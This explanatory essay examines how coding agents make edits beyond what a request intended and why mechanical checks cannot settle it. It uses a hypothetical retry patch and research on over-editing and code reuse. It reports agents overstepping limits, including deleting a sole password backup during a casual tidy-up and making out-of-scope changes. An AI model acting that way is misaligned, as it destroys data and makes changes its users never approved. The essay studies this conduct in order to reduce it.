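# Scope expectations in code changes that resist mechanical checks

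## What a request for a code change leaves unsaid

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, often as an issue, which is a short post on the project's page that reports a fault or asks for a feature. The agent also gets a copy of the repository, which holds the project's source code, tests, documentation, settings and change history. It searches for the relevant code, edits files, runs commands, reads the output and edits again until it has a result to hand over. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical example, which works on a temporary machine where it can run the project's tests. It is limited to one repository and one pull request per task, and to 59 minutes per session.

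The result is a diff, or patch, which lists the lines the change adds, removes or alters. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) defines it as the difference between the repository before the agent's first action and after its last, so it omits anything the agent tried and then undid. A pull request is a proposal to include a diff in the project's main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it keeps the diff, the discussion and the results of automated checks in one place, and reviewers can comment on single lines. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes to the project, then merges the pull request, asks for changes or rejects it.

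The automated checks are mostly tests and linters. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expected. A project's tests make up its test suite. Researchers who study bug fixes distinguish fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, from pass-to-pass tests, which already passed and must still pass. A linter reads source code without running it and reports patterns on a fixed list. For example, Pylint, a linter for Python, reports overlong lines and variable names that break the project's naming standard.

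Mechanical checks, such as tests, linters and caps on the number of changed lines, are fixed programs that give a verdict on a change without judgement. Such a check takes few resources to run and, except for tests that fail at random, gives the same verdict on the same change every time. It covers only what its author thought to include. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, gives an idea of how far people trust these checks. It uses programs to check basic correctness, build and lint rules, file limits and the size of the diff, and a language model to assess code quality by reading the diff against a written description (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

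Developers of coding agents also train on these verdicts, either as labels attached to examples, such as "acceptable" or the name of a fault, or as rewards, which are numbers that training is meant to raise. The simplest use of labels is as a filter. Developers have a strong model attempt many tasks, discard the runs whose patches fail the tests, and train a second model to imitate the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) compared this with imitating every run. A model trained on 5,000 successful runs solved 30.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python issues, and adding 5,000 failed runs lowered this to 28.5%. The filter therefore helps, but the second model still learns from every step of the runs that pass it, including any edit that the fix did not need.

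Reinforcement learning replaces the filter with a score. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the scoring program starts a fresh copy of the repository, applies the agent's patch, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that the agent typically sees the issue but not the tests. They trained with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task and learns only where their rewards differ. Suppose eight attempts all pass, but three of them also change a setting that no test covers. All eight receive a reward of 1, so the training does not distinguish between them.

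In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) list rewards other than test results, including similarity to a reference solution and the scores of learned evaluators. For resolving issues, though, they still recommend test results as the main signal wherever a project has usable tests.

### A retry in client.py

Suppose a project has a file, client.py, that sends requests to a web server. A user opens an issue with the text "retry when the server returns 503" (503 is the code for a server that is temporarily unable to answer). A maintainer assigns the issue to an agent and lets it edit client.py and nothing else. The permitted files for a task are the files the agent may edit, and here the list has one entry. The agent comes back with this patch, shortened a little:

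```diff
+import time

-DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 10
+DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30

+def backoff_delay(attempt):
+    return 2 ** attempt

-def mk_headers(token):
+def build_headers(token):

 def fetch(url, timeout=DEFAULT_TIMEOUT):
-    return send(url, timeout)
+    try:
+        response = send(url, timeout)
+        for attempt in range(3):
+            if response.status != 503:
+                break
+            time.sleep(backoff_delay(attempt))
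+            response = send(url, timeout)
+        return response
+    except Exception:
+        return None
```

A minus sign marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks an added one. The loop in the middle of `fetch` retries up to three times, pausing before each retry.

The rest of the patch does four other things. It raises the default timeout from 10 to 30 seconds, so the client waits longer for an answer when the calling code doesn't specify a limit. It catches every exception (Python's signal that something went wrong) and returns `None`, an empty value, instead. It adds a function, `backoff_delay`, that lengthens the pause after each failed attempt, although client.py could import the project's existing one from another file without changing that file. And it renames four functions, one of which appears in the excerpt. Nothing else in the repository calls those four by name, so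 the renaming breaks no tests. The whole test suite passes, the linter reports nothing under the project's configuration, and the list of changed files contains only client.py.

### Permission and expectation

"Scope" can mean permission, which covers the files and actions open to the agent, or expectation, which is what the person who asked would accept within those limits. The patch to client.py is within the agent's permission, but that doesn't show whether the person who asked would accept it.

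People often leave permission unsaid too. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four agent products a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files, one of them an old-looking backup that held the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four deleted the backup. But people can write permission down, and doing so works. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state what the agent was allowed to touch, and in none when it did. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports similar results. Out of 128 tasks per product, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. After the researchers added a statement of scope to each request, none of the products made such changes.

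Once there is a list of permitted changes, a program can enforce it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of agents that overstep. The benchmark compares the repository before and after a run and flags the run if the agent modified an existing file without being asked to. It also checks for unwanted edits inside a file by comparing the file's structure with a known correct version. This works because the tasks are ones like "move this function to another file", where the body of the function should not change. A request such as "retry when the server returns 503" has no single correct version to compare with.

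An implicit norm is an expectation that a request for a code change does not state but that the requester would still hold the agent to. Some implicit norms are written down elsewhere. For example, the contribution guide for Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent given a Jinja task that did not mention this requirement. The agent's patch passed all 171 functional checks and included new tests and updated documentation in the code, but it had no changelog entry.

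Other norms are visible only in the code. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the pieces a language model reads, has a recovery step for certain malformed characters that its fast encoder rejects, and a comment beside the step explains why it is there. In the same study, an agent added a way to encode text in chunks but left out the recovery step, and its change still passed all 18 functional checks.

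Some norms are nowhere in the repository. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, but break a business rule that nobody had recorded before an expert spotted the violation in the patch. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) distinguishes implicit context, which a reader could in principle infer from other material, from tacit context. The definition of an implicit norm given above covers both, but it seems fair to blame an agent only for missing what it could have inferred.

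Developers want agents to infer what a request leaves unsaid. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) analyses the standing rules that developers write for their agents. Alongside specific rules on naming or dependencies, it finds instructions to work out the right pattern from the project's existing code. By including such instructions, developers acknowledge that their list of rules is incomplete.

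### The four norms at stake

The first unstated expectation is that a change will follow the project's existing style and use its abstractions, which are functions or classes built for the rest of the code to reuse. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists reuse of existing abstractions among the constraints that users regularly leave unstated. This constraint bears on the line `def backoff_delay(attempt)` and the line that calls it. Two patches can behave identically and still differ on this norm. In a task that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent had to route every warning in a C++ project through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch failed the maintainer's criteria because the warning would be split if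 `LOG_WARNING()` ever sent its output somewhere else.

Design intent is the reasoning behind the way a project solves a problem, and it can exclude solutions that work. Before the patch added `except Exception` and `return None`, a failed request raised an exception, and the code that had called `fetch` decided how to handle it. The project may have intended this, but nothing in the issue indicates whether it did. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, who ran into a constraint of this kind. The contributor's first version implemented the requested feature but changed a public interface that other people's code relied on. A reviewer objected and proposed an extra parameter, which the contributor adopted. SWE-Gate turns review comments like this one into separate tests. Of 644 agent repairs that passed the functional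 tests, 221 failed the test for the reviewer's constraint, even though the agent had been given the constraint in those tasks.

Defaults and error handling should keep behaving as they did unless someone asked for them to change. This norm covers `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30`. It also covers `except Exception` and `return None`, which alter what every caller gets when a request fails for reasons unrelated to a 503. Edits of this kind are fairly common. Goel and colleagues took patches that had solved their tasks, undid one block of changed lines at a time and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a patch's code blocks were surplus, meaning the tests still passed without them. Of the surplus blocks that the researchers probed further, 89% did change behaviour, for instance by raising or swallowing an exception on some nearby input. In human developers' patches for the same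 issues, about 14% of the code blocks were surplus.

The last norm is that refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, should be proportionate to the task. Here it applies to the four renamings, such as `mk_headers` to `build_headers`, and to every other line in client.py that had to change because it calls a renamed function. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a fix that also rearranges neighbouring code is harder to review, riskier to carry back to older versions and less likely to be merged. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tries to turn this norm into a label, EXTRA_EDITS, for changes outside the target functions that have no counterpart in the human developer's version and that the targets do not mechanically require. Imports, type definitions and helper functions that a target uses count as required. Taken on its own, the renaming in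 client.py would fit that definition, assuming the human fix left the names alone, but the second backoff function would not, because the retry calls it.

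## Why a program cannot settle whether a change was wanted

The patch to client.py got past a test suite, a linter and a list of permitted files. A stricter set of checks would catch more of its faults, so it is natural to ask whether some set would catch them all. The argument that none can has three premises:

1. Whether a change is acceptable depends on facts outside the diff.
2. Nobody has recorded many of those facts anywhere a program could read them.
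3. Nobody can list in advance all the recorded facts that might matter.

If these hold, no program fixed in advance gives the right verdict on every change. It can still be right about a great many.

### The premises one by one

Two projects with identical copies of client.py could receive the same new line, `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30`. The line is welcome in one, where the maintainers agreed last month that 10 seconds was too short for their slow servers and that whoever next edited the file should raise the limit. It is a fault in the other, where a web page waits for `fetch` and its visitors leave after 10 seconds. A program that reads only the diff gets the same input from both projects, so it returns the same verdict for both and is wrong about one of them.

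Real projects disagree like this even in their written rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collects the contribution rules of 12 Python projects. Django requires an issue number in the commit message (the note saved with a change), and Flask prohibits one. Of 823 mandatory rules, only 12 resembled a rule in another project.

Letting the program read more than the diff helps only if the missing fact is written down somewhere. Dang and colleagues sorted rules by what a program would have to open to check them, such as the finished files or a record of the agent's actions. For the rules they label "judgment", there is nothing to open. The documentation states the rule but not what counts as passing, although a human reviewer applies it without difficulty. Their test is to try writing down the condition for failure. If that takes a word like "reasonably"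 or "appropriate", the condition isn't in the documentation.

Sometimes the written record and the code contradict each other. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) studied context files, which hold a project's standing instructions for coding agents. They checked 184 rules about which parts of a system may import which. The code already broke 33 of these rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The rules often described the architecture a team wanted rather than the one it had. A program can report that a new import follows the existing code but breaks the written rule, but it cannot determine whether the maintainers would object in this case.

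The purpose of a change is also mostly outside the diff. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) distinguishes a summary, which describes what changed, from an intent, which explains why. It predicts intent from the developer's conversation with the agent, the agent's plans and linked tasks. It leaves out the code change itself to avoid circular reasoning.

Even when somebody has recorded the facts, whoever writes a fixed check has to decide beforehand which of them to consult and what each one implies, and later changes raise questions that person never considered. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a case from SonarQube, a program that inspects source code for likely faults. One of SonarQube's rules told developers to remove an unused private field from a class, but doing so in this case would have broken the code. A later version of SonarQube treats this case separately, a change made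 only after somebody had run into the problem.

The premises don't apply equally to every kind of reviewer. Unrecorded facts are as much a problem for a language model, or for a person new to the project, as for a linter. But only checks that work from a list need the list to be complete. A trained model might therefore settle more cases than a linter using the same records, though it would still lack any facts they omit.

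### Detecting a change and judging it

A program can still detect changes. It can compare the old and new values of `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` and report that the default changed. It can also run both versions of the code on the same inputs and report where the outputs differ (differential testing). Whether anyone wanted the difference is a separate question, and tools built to detect such differences treat it that way.

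*Testora* (2025) describes a tool that runs code to find differences in behaviour, then uses a language model to judge whether each difference matches what the developer intended, based on the diff, the pull request's text and the functions' documentation. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) presents ORION, which first extracts the intent by reducing the pull request's title, description and diff summary to four fields, including the expected change in behaviour and whether old uses must keep working. It then generates tests and classifies the differences, partly by logical rules and partly with a language model.

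Both tools check a change against text that somebody wrote. The issue for client.py reads "retry when the server returns 503" and doesn't mention timeouts. The pull request description might have more detail, but the agent may have written it. If it included "raises the default timeout to 30 seconds", the change would look intended, even though only the agent had intended it. It therefore matters who wrote the title and summary, and *From Code Review to Code Critique* lists this among the factors that affect each source's relevance.

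### Missing specifications and undecidable properties

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, might seem to settle the matter faster. It states that every semantic property of programs, meaning a property of what a program does when it runs, is undecidable unless it holds for all programs or for none. A property is undecidable if no algorithm can give a correct yes or no for every program.

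The best-known case is whether a program ever stops. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) explains it roughly as follows. Suppose a function `halts(P, I)` always correctly returned whether program P stops on input I. Then someone could write a program that takes a program P and calls `halts(P, P)`, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text as input, this program stops exactly when `halts` returns no, so `halts` is wrong about it and cannot exist as supposed.

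The same limit applies to checking whether two programs behave identically. Suppose we change a program to return 1 wherever it would have finished. The changed program is equivalent to one that only returns 1 if, and only if, the original always stops. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no program can determine for every refactoring whether it preserved behaviour.

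This limit applies to answering for all programs, and a tool can avoid it by answering "don't know" in hard cases or by enforcing a stricter property that is decidable. Bagnara and colleagues reviewed MISRA C, a coding standard for critical software such as that in cars. Of its 175 guidelines, 158 depend only on the source code and the compiler, and 37 of those are undecidable. For many of the 37, they suggest a stricter substitute. For example, no algorithm can find every place where a program reads a variable before setting it, but a simple one can check that every variable gets a value where the code declares it.

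A missing specification has no such workaround. Suppose a program could answer every question about what code does. For client.py, it would report that callers now wait up to 30 seconds, that failed requests return `None`, and that the renamings don't affect behavior. The maintainer would still have to decide whether to accept the patch. A program can detect the timeout edit by comparing two numbers, so undecidability isn't what makes that edit hard to judge.

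MISRA Rule 2.2 has both problems. It bans "dead code", which it defines as any operation whose removal would not affect the program's behaviour. To prove compliance, a checker would have to compare the program with every version that lacks some combination of its operations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Bagnara and colleagues also think the ban is wrong in principle. They consider `x + OFFSET` justified in a program where `OFFSET` happens to be 0, because it lets the same code serve other configurations, but not `x + 0`, which behaves identically. They propose minimising "unjustified" code of this kind instead, but a checker cannot identify such code from behaviour alone.

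### Delta Residue Attribution

The most thorough mechanical attempt to identify unwanted edits applies much the same removal test to patches. Goel and colleagues, at Microsoft, published it in November 2026 under the name Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), and the earlier figures on surplus code come from it. It works in four steps:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits on the original files, noting which step last wrote each line. Discard the run if the result differs from the submitted patch.
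2. Split the patch into units. A unit is a contiguous block of changed lines in one file. Blocks with at most one unchanged line between them merge, and a new or deleted file is one unit.
3. Separate the code units from tests, documentation, configuration and formatting.
4. For each unit, restore the original lines, keep the rest of the patch and rerun the task's tests. If the tests now fail, the unit is needed. If they still pass, it is unneeded.

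In the notation below, S is the repository with the whole patch applied. O is the oracle, the procedure that decides whether a state of the code is acceptable. It returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. For a patch with k units, the necessity precision NP is the share of units that are needed:

```
n(u) = 1 − O(S without u)
NP   = (n(u1) + n(u2) + ... + n(uk)) / k
```

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with an issue where `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`. The agent's patch has four units: a type check, the fix, a renamed local variable and a debug logging line. Only removing the fix makes the test fail, so NP is 1/4.

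The result would be different for the patch to client.py, assuming that the task has a test for the 503 case and that at least two unchanged lines separate the blocks of the full patch. The test fails without the retry loop, so the loop's whole block counts as needed, including `except Exception` and `return None`. The duplicate helper `backoff_delay` counts as needed because the loop calls it. The renamings count as needed wherever a test runs the renamed function, because restoring an old name in one place breaks the code that uses the new name elsewhere. Only the timeout counts as unneeded, and even that depends on the layout. In the excerpt as printed, a single blank line separates the timeout from `import time`, so the two would merge into one unit, which the retry needs.

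The study covered 7,660 runs in which GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, using one of 18 models, solved its task. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, so a cap on changed lines would mostly block edits that a reviewer may well want.

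When only code was counted, 11% of agents' code units were unneeded, judged by the tests, compared with 14% of developers'. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers were about level, at 20% and 21%. Little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. On SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote 83% of their unneeded code units while constructing the fix, and only 154 of 3,987 (about 4%) while exploring or debugging.

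These averages understate how much code the tests mark as unneeded, because a patch with a single code unit scores 1 by definition, and half of the developers' patches have only one. Counting all units together, the tests mark 33% of the developers' code as unneeded, and about 26% of the agents'. The projects adopted the developers' patches, so it is hard to believe that a third of that code was surplus. More likely, the tests don't cover everything the developers meant to do.

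Goel and colleagues therefore built a stronger oracle. For each unit that the tests marked as unneeded, a language model wrote probes, which are short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The researchers ran the probes on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developer's patch. If the developer's patch behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the unit as needed. They also tried a looser oracle that counts a unit as needed if removing it changes behaviour at all. The table gives the average share of code units classified as needed on SWE-bench Verified.

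| A unit is needed if its removal... | Agents | Developers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| makes a test fail, or undoes behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour the probes detect | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

So, depending on the oracle, agents over-edit less than developers, more than developers, or slightly less. Under the stronger oracle, only 3% of a developer's code units are unneeded on average (about 5% if all units are pooled), but this is partly because the oracle uses the developer's patch as its reference. Since that patch always matches itself, developers score 97.0% in both of the last two rows.

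Using the developer's patch as the reference also treats one person's solution as the standard for what was wanted. The researchers probed 3,559 agent units that the tests had marked as unneeded. The developer's patch agreed with the agent's full patch on 35% of them and with the version lacking the unit on 45%. Some of that 45% is surely overreach, but an agent may have handled a case that the developer forgot, and the person who asked for the change might have been glad of it. The researchers prepared 80 units for people to label as required or over-editing but left the labelling for later, so the study has no human judgments for comparison.

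#### Removing the surplus

In ordinary use, there are no hidden task tests and no developer's patch to compare with. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of removing unneeded code without them. Automatic pruning removed a code unit whenever the available tests still passed without it. In the self-audit, a model (usually the one that wrote the patch) had to justify each block of the diff and drop whatever it couldn't justify. In the table, precision is the share of removed units that were unneeded under the stronger oracle, and recall is the share of all unneeded units that the method removed.

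| Method | Patches covered | Precision | Recall | Patches broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 1.8% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 13.4% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and the project's existing ones | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 10.9% |

The comparison isn't quite like for like, since pruning works only where the agent left a test command that runs reliably. Still, pruning broke one patch in nine, which is a lot of harm for the sake of tidiness. More than half of what it removed was needed, mostly to implement behaviour that neither the agent nor the project had tested.

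Among units that the task tests marked as unneeded, the models in the self-audit dropped 40.5% of those where the developer's patch behaved as if the unit weren't there, but only 14.7% of those where it behaved like the agent's full patch. The task tests cannot distinguish these two groups because they pass without the unit in both. A model that reads the issue and the diff can distinguish them to some extent, though it still misses about two thirds of the unneeded code.

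### Turning a named norm into a rule

A sceptic could reply that each fault in client.py can be described in a sentence, and that a program can then check for it. For example, "Use the project's own backoff function" could become a lint rule against defining another function with "backoff" in its name. If every norm can become a rule, the problem seems to be that nobody has taken the trouble to write the rules.

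Dang and colleagues had a language model extract 1,759 separate obligations from the 12 projects' documentation. Of these, 823 were mandatory and left evidence that a program could inspect, and the model turned each one into a short program. One part of the program selects what the rule applies to, and the other decides whether it passes. For example, Django requires the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense. The check passes if the line starts with a verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a human reading on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. Two engineers reviewed a sample of 150 checks, and the researchers estimate from this review that 87% of the full set encode their rule correctly. Checking a whole run takes about a fifth of a second or less, and the same run always gets the same verdict.

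Turning a norm into an automated check also leaves more attention for everything else. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) argues that repeating a linter's rules in an agent's instructions adds little and can distract the model from architectural constraints and domain rules. *Still Manual?* (2026) describes how to use a language model to compile written coding standards into linter settings, so creating the checks takes less work. It makes little sense to rely on reviewers to remember a norm that is easy to state exactly.

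Many norms lose part of their meaning when they are turned into automated checks. Dang and colleagues label only 294 of their 823 checks as exact. The other 529 look for a visible trace of what the rule requires. For example, the machine-learning library scikit-learn requires every deprecated function (one due for removal) to appear in a list in its documentation. The check confirms that someone edited the list, but not that they added the right name.

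Some norms leave no good trace for a program to check. The system in *ContextCov* (2026) turns agents' instruction files into executable checks, but it sends architectural rules that depend on meaning to a language model. *TellOnce* (2026) does something similar with users' corrections. One user wanted the agent to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. The resulting rule allows the agent to reword them, so comparing the old and new text won't show whether the explanation survived. When the system cannot validate any automated check for a rule, it keeps the rule as guidance only.

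The reply also conflates two claims. Even if every norm that someone names can be checked by some program, it doesn't follow that one program can check every norm, because someone has to name each norm first, and people often do so only after an agent has broken it. Someone also has to confirm that the rule matches what they meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues for turning informal wishes into checkable specifications, and regards this confirmation as the central bottleneck because only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

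Maintainers can avoid some of this by adopting a stricter rule than they want, as with the MISRA substitutes. Suppose the maintainers of client.py forbid any change to a constant whose name starts with `DEFAULT_` unless the issue has the label "defaults". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, and it would have stopped the 30-second timeout. It would also stop a welcome fix for an issue that reads "requests to slow servers fail too early", until a maintainer noticed and added the label. The program checks only for the label, so a maintainer still has to decide whether the change is wanted.

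## Matching a project's style and existing abstractions

A patch can match a project at three levels. Formatting is the layout of the text, such as indentation, line length and import order. Naming and idiom are choices between equally valid ways of writing the same thing, such as `mk_headers` and `build_headers`. Reuse means solving a problem with the functions and patterns the project already has for it. The patch to client.py failed at reuse because it added its own `backoff_delay`.

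Programs can check almost all formatting. Statistics about the project's code help with naming and idiom. Reusing existing abstractions depends on knowing what the project already has and what each part is for, and a fixed program contains little of that information.

### Formatting

A formatter rewrites a source file in one fixed layout. Once a project adopts one, a file has the right layout if running the formatter leaves it unchanged. According to Lu and colleagues, the FrontierCode task about `LOG_WARNING()` requires the agent to run the project's build command, which also formats the code, and make sure that no changes remain. This check can hardly be wrong about what the maintainers want, because they have agreed to accept whatever layout the formatter produces.

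Mistakes at this level also seem to matter little. In *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019) measured 50,092 pull requests to 117 Java projects against 37 criteria for layout, naming and comments. They compared each changed file before and after the pull request, and counted an inconsistency only if one version met a criterion and the other broke it. Half of the pull requests were inconsistent on three criteria or fewer. Inconsistency had only a small effect on whether maintainers merged a change and on how long they took to close it.

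### Naming, idiom and surprise

Developers also care about conventions that no formatter covers. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) found feedback about conventions in roughly a third of the code reviews they examined, and suggestions about naming in almost a quarter. They distinguish "laws", which a team states and enforces, from "mores", which are unwritten common practices. In one example, a reviewer at Microsoft objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` were not descriptive enough, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`, although the original code was also valid C# and did the same thing.

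Researchers tried to capture mores with statistics well before coding agents existed. The idea goes back to Hindle and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, who argued that most code is repetitive enough for a simple language model to predict. They used n-gram models, which estimate how likely each token (a name, keyword or symbol) is from the few tokens before it. The less likely a token, the more it surprises the model:

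```
surprise of a token     = −log2 P(token | the n − 1 tokens before it)
cross-entropy of a text = average surprise of its tokens
```

Suppose the backoff function in our example project is named `backoff`. The tokens `sleep (` occur 20 times in the project, and `backoff` comes next in 15 of them. A model that looks at the two preceding tokens gives `backoff` a probability of 15/20, which is a surprise of 0.4 bits. The name `backoff_delay` never follows those tokens, so plain counting would give it zero probability and infinite surprise. To avoid this, the models use smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen sequences. If smoothing gives `backoff_delay` a probability of 1 in 1,000, its surprise is about 10 bits, so the line stands out.

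Hindle and colleagues found that a language model's average surprise on English text fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the model took more preceding words into account. On ten Java projects it was much lower, in some cases under 2 bits, the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely tokens. Much of this regularity was specific to each project. When they trained a model on one project, its average surprise was always higher on the other nine than on unseen code from the same project. A model trained on a project can therefore give a rough measure of how much a piece of code looks as if it belongs there.

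Allamanis and colleagues built this into a tool called Naturalize. For a given name, the tool collects other names that appear in similar contexts in the project, substitutes each one, and compares the scores. It suggests an alternative only if it scores better than the original by a set margin. Developers can choose how many false alarms they will tolerate, and the tool estimates the margin needed to stay within that limit by testing itself on random pieces of the project's code. Its top suggestions for names were 94% accurate, and open-source projects accepted 14 of the 18 patches the researchers based on its output.

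*Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) applied the same scores to whole contributions. It found that rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's code than accepted ones, and that less similar changes were more likely to get a thorough review. *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues) found that code with bugs tends to be more surprising. These are tendencies across many changes, so judging any single change by its score could easily lead to a mistake.

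Unsurprising code can still be wrong because the model measures only how common something is. `except Exception` followed by `return None` is common in Python, so it would probably score well, even though it changes what every caller of `fetch` gets. Similarly, if the agent in the backoff example had named its duplicate function `backoff`, the call to it would have looked ordinary, but the project would still have had two backoff functions.

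Surprising code can also be right. Allamanis and colleagues point out that a rare name often signals unusual functionality, and that a tool should leave it alone. Their model replaces rare names with a single placeholder during training, so it learns the contexts where a rare name is normal. This protects rare names in contexts where the project already uses rare names, but it doesn't help with the first correct use of something new.

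### The LOG_WARNING task

FrontierCode's `LOG_WARNING()` task, set in a C++ project called jsonschema, turns on exactly such a first use. The new function had to add the prefix "warning:" by itself and always print to standard error, the output stream that programs use for diagnostics, whether or not the user had asked for verbose output. The simplest function that fits the request looks something like this:

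```cpp
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  std::cerr << "warning: ";
  return std::cerr;
}
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for the standard error stream. The function prints the prefix and hands the stream back, so that the calling code can write the message to it. Some of the project's warnings run over several lines, and there are two ways to write them:

```cpp
// The version the maintainer required
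LOG_WARNING() << "line one\n"
              << "line two\n"
              << "line three\n";

// The version Claude Opus 4.8 consistently chose
LOG_WARNING() << "line one\n";
std::cerr << "line two\n";
std::cerr << "line three\n";
```

Both print the same text to the same place, but the call site in the second version assumes that the stream behind `LOG_WARNING()` is `std::cerr`. Nothing in the code enforces this.

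Suppose the maintainers later decide to send warnings to a log file. They change `LOG_WARNING()` to return the file's stream, which should be the only edit they need. With the required version, the whole message goes to the file. With Opus's version, the first line goes to the file and the other two still go to the terminal. Similarly, if the maintainers added a quiet mode in which `LOG_WARNING()` discards its output, users would still see the last two lines of the warning. The compiler wouldn't report either problem, so whoever made the change would have to search the codebase for stray lines, which the function was meant to make unnecessary.

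It seems reasonable for the maintainer to have made this a blocker, a criterion whose failure alone makes a patch unacceptable. An agent could object, with some justification, that the request itself specified standard error for all warnings, and the later change may never come. But the request also called for the warnings to be encapsulated, meaning that one function should decide where they go and the rest of the code shouldn't depend on that decision. The required version is also no harder to write.

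The simpler checks do badly here. Both versions pass tests that compare the printed text. A language model trained on the repository before the change would have had no examples of `LOG_WARNING()` in its training data, but it would have had examples of `std::cerr` if the old warnings used it, so its score might well favour the wrong version. A lint rule against `std::cerr` outside the logging file would catch the fault, but it would also forbid the program's other, legitimate writes to standard error. To do better, the rule would have to recognise which lines belong to the same warning.

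### How often agents miss what a project already has

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The pull requests date from the tool's first two months, February to April 2025, so they reflect models much weaker than today's. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a matched set of pull requests made without the agent.

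Of the 475 merged pull requests, 214 (45.1%) changed between submission and merging. The researchers read the later commits and sorted them by purpose, and some pull requests fell into several categories. Style fixes appeared in 50 of the 214 (23.4%), or about one in ten of all merged pull requests, and refactoring appeared in 58 (27.1%), or about one in eight. Only bug fixes (47.7%) and documentation (29.0%) were more common.

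A program could have requested most of the style fixes. One reviewer, for example, removed unused imports and sorted the rest. The refactoring tended to need more knowledge of the project. One reviewer found the same start-up logic in several places and moved it into a shared module. One of the pull requests that maintainers rejected had bypassed the project's own mechanism for serialization, which converts data into a form that can be stored or sent.

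Developers also revised 41.5% of the merged pull requests made without the agent, and the difference between the two rates is not statistically significant. The study did not sort those revisions by purpose, so it gives no human rate for style fixes or refactoring. These figures therefore don't show that agents match a project's style worse than people do.

For reuse alone, the most detailed measurements come from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*. They built 75 chains of five tasks each on five Python libraries. Each task describes the behaviour wanted without naming the library functions that would help, and the agent's own code stays in the repository for the next task. Every task also has a reference solution that calls certain existing functions, which the researchers treat as the ones to reuse:

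```
reuse rate = reference functions the agent's code calls / all reference functions
```

Across four models run in two agent programs, even the best combination missed 24.3% of the relevant library functions and 13.6% of the relevant functions it had written itself in earlier tasks. The share of task chains containing at least one function that repeated the logic of an existing one rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

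The researchers also recorded which functions the agents had opened. Agents read 83.6% of the relevant library functions in the first task but only 35.4% in the fifth, so part of the problem is that they look at less of the library in later tasks. But they read nearly all of their own earlier functions, and the share they reused still fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth.

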